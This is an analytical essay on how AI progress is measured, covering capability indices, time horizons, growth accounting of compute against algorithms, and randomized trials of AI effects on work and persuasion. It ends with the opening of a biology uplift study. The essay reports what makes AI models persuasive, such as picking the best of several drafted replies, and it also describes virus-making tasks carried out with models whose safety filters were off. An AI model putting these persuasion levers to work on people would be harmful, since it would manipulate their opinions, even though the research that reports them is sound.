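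Epoch AI looked for a change in the pace of progress on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and WeirdML. It found strong evidence that progress since 2023 had sped up on all except WeirdML. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted those three measures best. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the rest. Several other upward-bending curves also fitted individual measures well, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

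METR's original report suggested that horizons might be doubling every three to five months rather than every seven, but the blog post *METR Time Horizons* points out that this was based on only six data points.

Agreement among three measures is strong evidence if their errors are independent, but here they may not be, because the tests changed at about the same time as the models. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 involve mathematics, coding or multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. The newer benchmarks also separate models more sharply. In Epoch's fit, their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks.

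Steeper slopes cause no error if they are estimated correctly, because the formula divides by the slope. But Ho and colleagues' method penalises large values to keep the estimates stable, and without that penalty the newer slopes are about twice as steep as the older ones. If the true ratio is 2 and the fit uses 1.5, gains on the newer benchmarks will look a third larger than they are. Correcting Epoch's 14 points a year for reasoning models by that amount gives 10.5, still well above the 6 for other models. This calculation is rough, because changing the slopes also changes everything else in the fit. It suggests that the newer benchmarks' steeper slopes could explain a large part of the ECI's speed-up, but probably not all of it.

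A harder problem arises where old and new benchmarks meet. Suppose four models take two tests.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not taken |
| B | 90% | 10% |
| C | 95% | 20% |
| D | Not taken | 80% |

If the old test has a slope of 1, B is 2.2 units ahead of A, and C is 0.75 ahead of B. The logarithms of B's and C's odds on the new test differ by 0.81, so that test's slope must be 0.81/0.75, or about 1.09. That puts D 2.6 units ahead of C.

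Suppose the old test's answer key is wrong for 3% of the questions, so that a perfect model would score 97%. B and C are then closer to the maximum score, and the gap between them grows to 1.3 units. The slope of the new test falls to 0.62. D's lead over C grows to 4.5 units, while B's lead over A grows only to 2.5. If the steps from A to B and from C to D each took a year, progress sped up by 79%, rather than the 16% calculated without accounting for the errors. Failing to detect the errors would therefore hide most of the acceleration, and a different mistake about the shape of the curve could make progress appear to accelerate when it hadn't.

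METR's task suite also combines short tasks with long ones. A long task usually requires many correct steps in a row. A model that gets 90% of steps right will complete about 35% of ten-step tasks, and one that gets 95% right will complete about 60%. Long tasks may therefore separate models more sharply than single steps do, but METR fits one slope to each model's results on the whole suite. As a result, better results on short tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. If we change Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes, its horizon falls by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The best models moved on from the single-step tasks to the longer ones around the time of the apparent speed-up, so METR's measure and the ECI may share a flaw.

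WeirdML has no join between old and new tests, and it showed no acceleration, as we would expect if the joins were responsible for the acceleration on other measures. But learning to reason at length may have helped less with WeirdML's tasks, so this one benchmark can't settle whether the joins were responsible.

Epoch AI's scores for models without the reasoning feature also rose faster after June 2024. The best score rose from 126.2 to 130.0 in the fifteen months to that date, or about 3 points a year, and then to 137.6 in the next eight months, or about 11 points a year. Epoch's intervals for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 are consistent with an earlier rate of 0 to 7 points a year and a later one of 7 to 14. Choosing June 2024 as the dividing date after seeing the scores probably exaggerates the contrast. Still, if reasoning fully explained the acceleration, the other models should have kept improving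 at their old pace. Either developers also found ways to improve ordinary models faster, or the scale stretched for all models at about that time.

Researchers could test these explanations by running the models of 2023 to 2025 on both old and new benchmarks, which would fill many of the gaps in the table. They could also invent models that improve at a constant rate, generate scores for them on the same benchmarks with the same gaps, and fit the ECI to those scores. If the invented models appeared to accelerate, the method would be at fault. Finally, they could let the shape of the curve vary between benchmarks. If a trend without acceleration then fitted just as well, the scores alone couldn't establish that progress had accelerated.

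The jump between non-reasoning and reasoning models is a safer finding than the change of pace, because stretching the scale doesn't change which model scores higher. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, scored 142.7, while GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model released two months later, scored 137.6, and their 90% intervals don't overlap.

### Epoch's revision and its defence of the scale

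In November 2026 Epoch AI revised the ECI to use Bayesian statistics. It now calculates a range of plausible values for all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, instead of a single best value for each. A model's ECI is the mean of its range, and Epoch AI reports a 90% interval around it. The two models that define the scale, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have no interval, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

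The new method handles sharp and noisy benchmarks better. It uses the scores to estimate how much slopes usually vary and how noisy each benchmark is. Epoch also includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where a benchmark is most informative. But the intervals are still calculated using the logistic curve, so they don't account for the possibility that a different curve is right.

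Epoch AI argues that the ECI scale is linear in a useful sense, because a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The trend's slope has no meaning by itself, but a change in the slope shows that progress has sped up or slowed down. Epoch adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with ECI points.

The formula supports a precise version of this claim. Five extra points multiply a model's odds of a right answer on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the model starts, about 1.5 for WeirdML and 2.9 for ARC-AGI. Anyone predicting benchmark scores can use this rule and check it. But whether equal increases in the odds are equally impressive depends on the task. Passengers would care far more if a self-driving car went from completing 99% of trips without a crash to 99.9% than if it went from 50% to 91%, although both changes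 multiply the odds by about ten.

### Same ranking, different trend

Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence*, a price index for AI, shows that the choice of benchmarks can affect a trend while barely changing how models rank. When Zhu dropped suspect benchmarks, the rankings in the two versions had a correlation of 0.998, but the yearly price trend moved by 0.49 log points, a factor of about 1.6. If prices fell to a tenth of their level each year in one version, they would fall to about a sixth or a sixteenth in the other.

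The harness can matter even more. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, the difference would equal 30 ECI points, or more than two years of progress at 14 points a year. The rise from 99% to 99.9% would account for 11 of those points.

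The ECI wouldn't move nearly as far, because it combines many benchmarks. But Ho and colleagues note that the scores they took from outside sources generally came from different harnesses for different models. If harnesses have improved along with models, some of the trend in the ECI comes from the harnesses. The trend would still be a reasonable measure of what customers can do with the best available system, but it would overstate how much the models themselves have improved.

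Choosing different tasks can also change the trend. In November the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google about their own use of AI. He says the length of real tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because testers have to be able to mark the results automatically.

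That is a good reason to distrust METR's chart as a guide to ordinary work. But staff choose which jobs to give an AI model and may give it messier ones as it improves. Its success rate on real work could then rise slowly even as it got better at every kind of job. Four months is also a short time. Both sides measure in hours of human work, so converting between scales won't resolve the disagreement. They would have to compare models on the same tasks.

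METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has sped up 1.9 times has similar weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the company's index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look fast. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes the company's unreleased models. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, a wider range than its confidence interval.

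### Claims that survive a change of scale

Stretching the scale in any way changes the gaps between scores but not their order or the models' release dates, so claims about order and delays still hold. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in July 2026 with an ECI of 157.3. GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that score in March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind the frontier, or about three to seven months allowing for the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score. A different choice of benchmarks could still change the order.

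The claim that progress has doubled its speed stays true if we change the scale's zero or unit, but it may not if we stretch some parts of the scale more than others. METR's acceleration factor of 1.9 would disappear if a point gained since October 2025 were worth only about half as much as one gained before. The factor of 1.4 that METR found across all developers would disappear if such a point were worth about 70% as much, which is easier to believe. Large accelerations are therefore less likely than small ones to result from the choice of scale, if the same tests and harnesses cover the whole period.

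"The horizon doubles every four months" remains true if we measure the horizon in seconds or with slower programmers, provided they are slower by the same factor on every task. But a doubling horizon doesn't imply that AI becomes twice as capable every four months. Even the claim that "GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet" depends on where Epoch sets the zero of its scale.

A causal claim can also hold when the scale changes, although its form may change. Under the AI Futures Project's rule that revenue grows tenfold for every 15 ECI points, each point adds more revenue than the last. But if the time horizon doubles every 5 points, it grows eightfold over the same 15 points, so revenue grows nearly in proportion to the horizon. If better models caused the growth in revenue, they did so on either scale, but the increasing return to each point is partly a result of measuring capability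 in ECI points.

We don't need a capability scale to state Amodei's worry that risk prevention won't keep up with AI. We can ask how many months pass between the day a model can first break into a bank's computers and the day the bank can stop it.

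## Splitting progress into compute, algorithms and other inputs

Whichever scale we choose, developers raise a model's score by using more training compute, better methods or better data. To estimate how much each contributed, researchers have borrowed a technique from economics called growth accounting. In both fields it leaves much of the growth unexplained, and people often give the unexplained part a name that sounds like a cause.

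### The residual in economics

Suppose a country's output Y depends on its capital K, meaning machines and buildings, and its labour L:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

A stands for everything else that affects output. The growth rates then add up:

growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1 − α) × growth of L

Economists can measure output, capital and labour, and they can estimate α from the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. They can't measure A, so they find its growth by subtraction. If output and capital both grow by 3% a year, labour grows by 1% and α is 0.3, the inputs account for 1.6 points of growth and A for the other 1.4.

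Economists call this remainder the Solow residual, after Robert Solow, who published the method in 1957. He attributed about seven eighths of the growth in American output per hour worked between 1909 and 1949 to the residual, which he called technical change. Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870*, had already found that extra resources per head explained little of the growth in output per worker since the 1870s, and called the unexplained part a "measure of our ignorance".

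Abramovitz's name for it is more accurate, because the residual includes not only new technology but also better schooling, better management and any errors in measuring capital. When later economists counted schooling as an input, the residual for the same years shrank.

### From capability scores to a rate of progress

AI researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the rise in capability that training compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this to how economists estimate the Solow residual. In the simplest version, capability equals algorithmic efficiency times training compute, or C = A × T. If capability rises twelvefold while compute rises fourfold, efficiency must have tripled.

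Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to the scores behind the ECI, which rise with the logarithm of compute:

C = k ln F + b

Here C is a model's score on the original scale and F is its training compute. The slope k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is everything else that affects the score.

To estimate k, they needed models that differed in compute but not in method. They found enough data on three families from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), each with four models of different sizes that Meta had trained in much the same way. The average slope was 0.168, so ten times as much compute raises the score by about 0.39.

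They then subtracted k ln F from each model's score to get its b. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To express this as a saving in compute, they calculated how much extra compute would have raised the score by the same amount:

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

So the compute needed for a given score fell to about a sixth each year.

This figure depends heavily on k. It is 4 times a year with the slope from LLaMA 2 alone (0.20) and 20 times with the slope from LLaMA 3.1 (0.12). The lower slope gives the higher figure because, if extra compute raises scores less, something else must have produced more of the rise. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1 to 50. The frontier score rose by about 0.55 a year, of which b accounts for roughly 47% using the LLaMA 2 slope and 73% using the LLaMA 3.1 slope.

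### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

Earlier studies found slower progress than this. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, the usual figure was 3-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. It came from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by some of the Epoch researchers behind the ECI, and covered only pre-training, the main training run on a large body of text.

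That paper assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Its lead author, Anson Ho, says in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that this was clearly false. He accepts that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower, but thinks that progress since then, including later stages of training, has been faster. His best guess is now 10 times a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used METR's time horizon instead of the ECI and got about 3.5 times a year.

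The highest of these estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which Aaron Scher wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI. Scher took a dozen score levels on Artificial Analysis's index. For each level, he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to the fall in compute. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average using weights he chose himself was about 60-fold.

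| Estimate | Times a year | Uncertainty | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | 2 to 40 | Mostly pre-training, measured by time horizon |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | Frontier models, mostly pre-training |
| Anson Ho's guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | All training |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 |

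Unlike the others, MIRI's figure measures how fast developers catch up to a level of capability that already exists. A developer that is catching up knows that level is possible and can train its model on the output of models that have reached it. A company at the frontier has neither advantage. A government that wants to know how soon a small group could reproduce a dangerous model needs the catch-up rate, but that rate would be a poor guide to how fast the frontier would move if companies couldn't get more chips.

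Scher checked his result against two of Alibaba's models. The newer one beat a model released seven and a half months earlier with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold reduction a year. But his estimates at individual score levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Rohin Shah, one of Ho's co-authors, said such a wide spread showed the method was unreliable, but he agreed that 3-fold a year was too low for catching up.

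Scher and Shah then made forecasts that differed less than their arguments did. Scher expected that by 29 September 2026 some model would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score of about 65 on the Artificial Analysis index with a twentieth of its training compute, and Shah expected about a thirteenth. Artificial Analysis has since changed its index, so current scores can't be used to check the forecasts.

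### What the residual absorbs

None of these methods has a separate term for data. Developers now filter web text much more carefully, pay experts to write practice tasks and use existing models to generate training material. Anson Ho suspects that most of the measured progress comes from better data, which would make "algorithmic" the wrong word for it. Surge AI, which supplies such data, took in more than $1 billion in revenue in 2025. If developers published what they spent on data, analysts could move part of the residual into the measured inputs, as economists did with schooling.

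Distillation means training a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT and took 3% of the compute to train, a 33-fold gain in efficiency if we ignore the compute used to train BERT. But DistilBERT couldn't have been made without BERT, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute, so there is no gain if we count both. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models they knew to be distilled, while Scher kept them because a developer that is catching up can use other companies' models. Both choices make sense for the questions they were asking, though developers often don't say whether they used distillation.

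After pre-training, developers train models further, for example to reason at length. On some benchmarks, the first reasoning models did as well as ordinary models pre-trained with about ten times as much compute. Developers rarely publish how much compute this later training uses, so its effect is also counted in the residual.

The effect of letting a model work longer on each question also looks like more efficient training in Scher's figures. He used each reasoning model's score at its highest effort setting but counted only the compute for training it, leaving out the extra effort that customers pay for every time they use the model.

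A residual can also reflect differences between companies. GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI released Grok 4, performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. This gap probably reflects the companies' different choices rather than a month of progress, which would imply an annual rate of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

This limits what the residual can explain. From the claim that scores rose because of algorithmic progress, we learn only that compute wasn't the whole cause. To say more, researchers have to identify the improvements and test them.

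### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran such tests. They trained small Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, replacing one modern component at a time with an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the modern components cut the compute by less than half, and together they cut it by a factor of less than ten. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* had implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

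The researchers found a likely reason for the gap when they compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better level. They extended these trends to the compute used in a large 2023 training run and estimated that an early type of Transformer would have a 352-fold advantage.

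Another gain that depends on scale came from dividing compute differently between model size and the amount of training text. Developers had followed a 2020 rule that made large models too big for their data, and a better rule from 2022 cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the same scale. All the other improvements in the estimate gave a combined factor of only 2.6. Multiplying these two factors by the earlier scale-dependent gain gives a total of about 3,360, or a factor of 2.1 per year from 2012 to 2023. The two scale-dependent gains make up 88% of that total in logarithms.

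A gain of this kind can keep growing without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of modern Transformers of the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency advantage grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against a slightly simpler Transformer, so by the second measure there is no progress. An analyst who looks only at the residual might infer a steady stream of discoveries, when developers had mostly used more compute to train models based on an existing one.

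Developers with little compute have gained much less. For very small training runs, the researchers estimate an improvement of about 20-fold over a decade. Chips that followed Moore's law, with transistor counts doubling about every two years, would have improved 32-fold in that time.

The large numbers come from a long extrapolation. The biggest LSTM in the experiments had about 20 million parameters, and the researchers extended its trend across more than five orders of magnitude of compute. They didn't test better data or post-training. Anson Ho also points out that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than gains from scale do.

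Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their employers were building ever larger models. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that suit small training runs. So the experiments are evidence that past progress in methods depended on growing compute, but weaker evidence that progress would stop if compute stopped growing.

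### When the shares depend on the order of counting

If better methods need more compute to be of any use, there may be no fact about how much each contributed. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which

C = min(A, T) × T

The first factor is whichever is smaller, algorithmic efficiency or training compute. Suppose both start at 1 and rise to 10.

| What changes | A | T | C |
|---|---|---|---|
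| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Algorithms only | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Compute only | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 100 |

Capability rises a hundredfold. If we count algorithms first, they add nothing, and compute gets credit for the whole rise. If we count compute first, it multiplies capability by 10, and algorithms then multiply it by 10 again, so each gets half the credit on a log scale. The usual residual, C divided by T, also gives algorithms a tenfold gain, because it amounts to counting compute first.

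Averaging the results from the two orders would give algorithms a quarter of the credit, which might be a fair way to divide a bonus but doesn't describe anything that happened.

The simpler formula, C = A × T, gives a definite answer only if we count in multiples. With the same numbers, each input multiplies capability by 10, whichever changes first. But if we count in points, the first change adds 9 and the second adds 90.

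The experiments with LSTMs and Transformers had a similar result. The gains measured in separate tests multiplied to 21.7, but all the changes together saved only a factor of 7.9, so assigning credit from the separate tests would overstate the real improvement nearly threefold.

Causal questions still have answers in these cases. In the table, capability would have been 10 instead of 100 without the better algorithms, and 1 without the extra compute. These losses of 90% and 99% can add up to more than 100% because each input was necessary for most of the rise. It is therefore better to ask what would have happened if compute had stayed the same than what share of progress came from compute.

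### Does time or effort drive the trend?

Forecasters often describe algorithmic progress as a rate per year, as though it came with the passage of time. People describe Moore's law in the same way. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright had proposed a different kind of law for aircraft, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever built doubles. We can write the two as

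Moore: cost = a × e^(−mt)

Wright: cost = b × x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is the total number built so far, and the other letters are constants. If x grows exponentially, as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes b × e^(−wgt), which has the same form as Moore's law. For example, if costs fall by 20% with each doubling of total production, and total production doubles every two years, costs fall by 20% every two years. Both laws fit equally well as long as production keeps growing at that pace. If production stopped, costs would keep falling under Moore's law but not under Wright's.

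To separate the effect of production experience on costs from that of a trend over time, researchers need a period in which production changed for some reason other than cost. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used the Second World War, when the American government ordered huge numbers of aircraft, ships and other military goods to fight the war, not because they had become cheap. They attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to production experience and the other half to a trend over time. That trend would include research elsewhere and anything else that improved steadily during the war, so it isn't evidence that time itself lowers costs.

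Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued more generally in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that Moore's law depends on the researchers who design the chips. If those researchers could think much faster, he argued, we shouldn't expect Moore's law to keep the same pace per calendar year. This seems right, because chips improve only through people's work. But we can't infer from this how much faster chips would improve, since engineers also have to build factories and wait for test results.

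The history of chips supports his main point. Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), estimated that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The trend looked steady because companies kept increasing their research effort. Someone who looked only at the trend might have expected it to continue without more researchers.

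If compute grows more slowly, the effect on AI progress depends on whether algorithms improve with time or with experimental compute. Suppose training compute has been growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so their product has been growing twelvefold. Now suppose the logarithmic growth rate of all compute, including compute for experiments, halves, so that training compute only doubles each year. If algorithms improve with time, efficiency still triples each year and the product grows sixfold. If the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency is proportional to that of experimental compute, it halves too, so efficiency grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, each year and the product by about 3.5.

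Whitfill and colleagues built a model of the second kind, in which halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. They compared models of different sizes within two families and found that the time horizon rose with training compute at a fairly constant rate. This supports one part of their model but, as they acknowledge, doesn't show that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. They assume that a shortage of researchers, human or AI, isn't what holds progress back.

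Past data can't easily settle this because all the candidates have grown together. According to estimates Cunningham and colleagues collected, each year leading AI companies increased their staff two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. Those rates are close to the usual estimate for algorithmic efficiency. To separate the effects of chips and researchers, we would need to observe a company that lost access to chips but kept its researchers, or the reverse.

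### How far progress reduces to its inputs

The usual split also counts compute too narrowly. In 2024, only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development went into the final training runs of models it released. The rest went into experiments and other training. When those experiments led to a better method, the gain appeared in the residual as an algorithmic improvement, although finding the method had also taken compute.

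Most of the rise in frontier models' scores probably comes from inputs that companies paid for, if we count experiments, researchers' work and data as well as the final training run. We can't yet confirm this by adding up each input's contribution, because companies don't publish most of the figures and each input's effect depends on the others. There is little evidence of a separate force that improves models regardless of spending.

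But spending doesn't fully determine what researchers find. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the change from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the gain up to 2023, measured on a log scale. In 2016, nobody could have calculated the size of that gain from research budgets, even if another team would soon have made the same discovery.

A government that limited the supply of chips would slow the growth of training compute. It would also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers could run fewer experiments and would have less chance to use methods that work best at large scale. If the government's advisers assumed that algorithms would keep improving threefold a year regardless, they would probably overestimate how much AI would still progress.

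## Experiments that change the model and measure the effect

Researchers can give different AI models to similar people and measure the results, instead of working back from a total to its inputs as growth accounting does. If better models raise productivity or change people's minds, they should have larger effects than worse models.

### What random assignment isolates

Firms using the newest model may earn more than firms using an older one because well-run firms buy new tools sooner. If an economist instead assigns models to people at random, the groups will be similar on average in skill, motivation and everything else, so any difference between them too large to be chance comes from the models. Random assignment also comes close to Woodward's definition of an intervention, because it affects people's work only through the model they receive.

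But these trials randomly assign people to whole models. A newer model usually has more training compute, better data and different post-training (the later training that shapes how it responds). A trial with 300 people and 13 models can show that one model helps more than another, but not which of these differences is responsible, because the researchers didn't randomly assign compute or data to the models. Giving people a better model is therefore an ambiguous intervention on capability unless the researchers hold the other ingredients fixed.

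A trial also changes the model for only a few people, whereas AI progress changes it for their competitors too. A translator who becomes faster than her rivals may earn more, but if all translators become faster, the price of a translation may fall instead.

### Speed and quality at work

The economist Ali Merali ran two trials that each compared 13 language models. In the first, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali had 300 professional translators translate short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and gave them either one of the models or no AI. The models' training compute varied by a factor of just over 100, and the largest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Translators without AI took ten minutes per text on average, and those with a model took just under seven.

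Among translators with AI, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 12.3% less time and grades 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale. The 12.3% comes from a regression that measures time in seconds. Another regression in the paper uses the logarithm of time, which gives less weight to very slow translations, and implies a reduction of about 9%.

Slower translators benefited much more. Merali divided the translators by how quickly they had translated a first text without AI. Ten times as much compute cut the slower group's time by 21.1% and the faster group's by 4.9%. These reductions were about 90 and 21 seconds per text, and the smaller one could easily be due to chance.

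A year later, Merali (2025) ran a similar trial with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, described in a second paper with the main title *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included analysing a test of a website's design and choosing a steel supplier. The trial used 13 models, which Merali describes by release date and training compute rather than by name. Merali reports that each year of model progress cut task time by 8%.

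The 8% figure mixes the effect of a newer model with the effect of having one at all. Merali included the people who had no AI, about a third of the sample, and treated them as if they had a model from November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. This may also explain why grades for analytical tasks rose by 0.38 points per year of release date when Merali included people without AI, but didn't rise with training compute among people with AI.

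Merali used subtraction to estimate how much of the time saved came from compute and how much from algorithms. Among people using AI, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 6% less time. Compute had grown about sixfold a year, which implies a saving of 4.8% a year. Subtracting this from the total saving of 8.3% a year leaves 3.5%, which Merali attributes to algorithmic progress and compares to the Solow residual. The paper's abstract gives the shares as 56% for compute and 44% for algorithms, but these numbers work out to 58% and 42%, which match the shares in the paper's discussion.

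The split is too uncertain for the difference to matter. For ten times as much compute, the 95% interval implied by the standard error runs from 16% less time to 6% more, so compute could account for all of the saving or none of it. The estimate also doesn't adjust for release date. If the larger models were generally newer, some of the apparent effect of compute may come from better data or methods.

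AI helped less with tasks that required several steps in other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet. Participants earned a fixed fee per task and a bonus for good work. AI raised their earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks but by only $0.34 on multi-step ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Participants had only a chat window with limited access to tools, so the interface may have been the obstacle. There is little evidence that model progress helped less with multi-step work. Merali reports that newer models cut time by 10.7% a year on analytical tasks and 4.8% on multi-step ones, but the estimates are about 10.5% and 9.6% after adjustment for participants' backgrounds.

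The models' ability had little effect on the quality of people's work with them. When the models did the analytical tasks alone, a tenfold increase in training compute raised their grades by 0.51 points on the seven-point scale, and the best models scored over 6. People averaged about 3.5 without AI and about 4.35 with it, regardless of their model's training compute. People using the weaker models scored higher than those models did alone, while people using the best models scored lower than those models did alone.

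Merali's explanation is that people can improve a draft only if it is slightly better than their own work. Participants may also have stopped when they thought the answer was good enough for the bonus, which required a grade of 5. Translators with better models did get better grades, so the limit doesn't apply to everyone who uses AI.

Merali uses the second trial to predict that AI could raise American productivity by about 20% in a decade. The calculation starts with an 81% rise in base pay per minute among people with AI and assumes that task time will keep falling by 8% a year. But the 81% is measured against a baseline for one reference task. Relative to the average for everyone without AI, the rise was 50%, and using that figure would lower the forecast to about 14.5% even if the 8% trend continued.

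### What makes a model persuasive

Persuasion researchers have come closer to changing one factor at a time. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited nearly 77,000 British adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Most of them discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group.

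To isolate the effect of scale, the researchers gave the same conversational training to open models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Among these models, ten times as much training compute raised persuasion by 1.83 points. Among models that companies had tuned in their own ways, the estimate was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, but differences in tuning could have hidden any advantage the larger models had.

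The researchers also tested changes that left the model the same. For example, they used a second AI model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would persuade the participant most, and sent that one. They also randomly assigned prompts, each with a different strategy. The table gives the average gains.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
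| Selecting the best draft reply, with open models | 2.32 |
| A prompt to give facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much training compute, across all models | 1.59 |
| Selecting the best draft reply, with company-tuned models | 0.63 |
| Using personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Training open models on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |

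The largest gain in persuasiveness came from whatever OpenAI changed between two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe had the same training compute. If the trend for compute continued, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to get the same gain. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, although those models probably took about 5 and 12 times as much compute to train. The researchers attribute the difference to post-training, but they couldn't see what OpenAI had done, so the comparison is between whole models and doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

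Which change had the largest effect also depends on how large each change was. Estimated compute rose about 64,000-fold between the smallest and largest models in the study, and the trend implies a gain of more than 7 points for that increase. Scale mattered most over that whole range, while post-training made the largest difference among the best models. Selecting replies also made a model with only 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so a government that monitored only training compute could miss a very persuasive model.

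The newer GPT-4o's factual claims were also accurate less often than the older version's, by 12.5 percentage points. Someone who cared about honest debate might call the same update a step backwards.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still changed people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

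The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to about the debaters' length and speed, roughly 55 words after a 92-second wait, its advantage over the coached debaters fell to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6 points. The limits would not have changed the models' benchmark scores. This suggests that a messaging platform's rules could matter as much as a better model, though we can't tell whether length or speed mattered more because the researchers changed both together.

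Claude Opus 4.6 also raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and gave about 21 pence more after talking to the model than after a conversation about something else, compared with about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations. People who had opted into a paid study may also listen for longer than ordinary voters would.

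### Capable models with little measured benefit

By 2025, leading language models outscored experts on some biology benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models helped people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked on tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI. The other half could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

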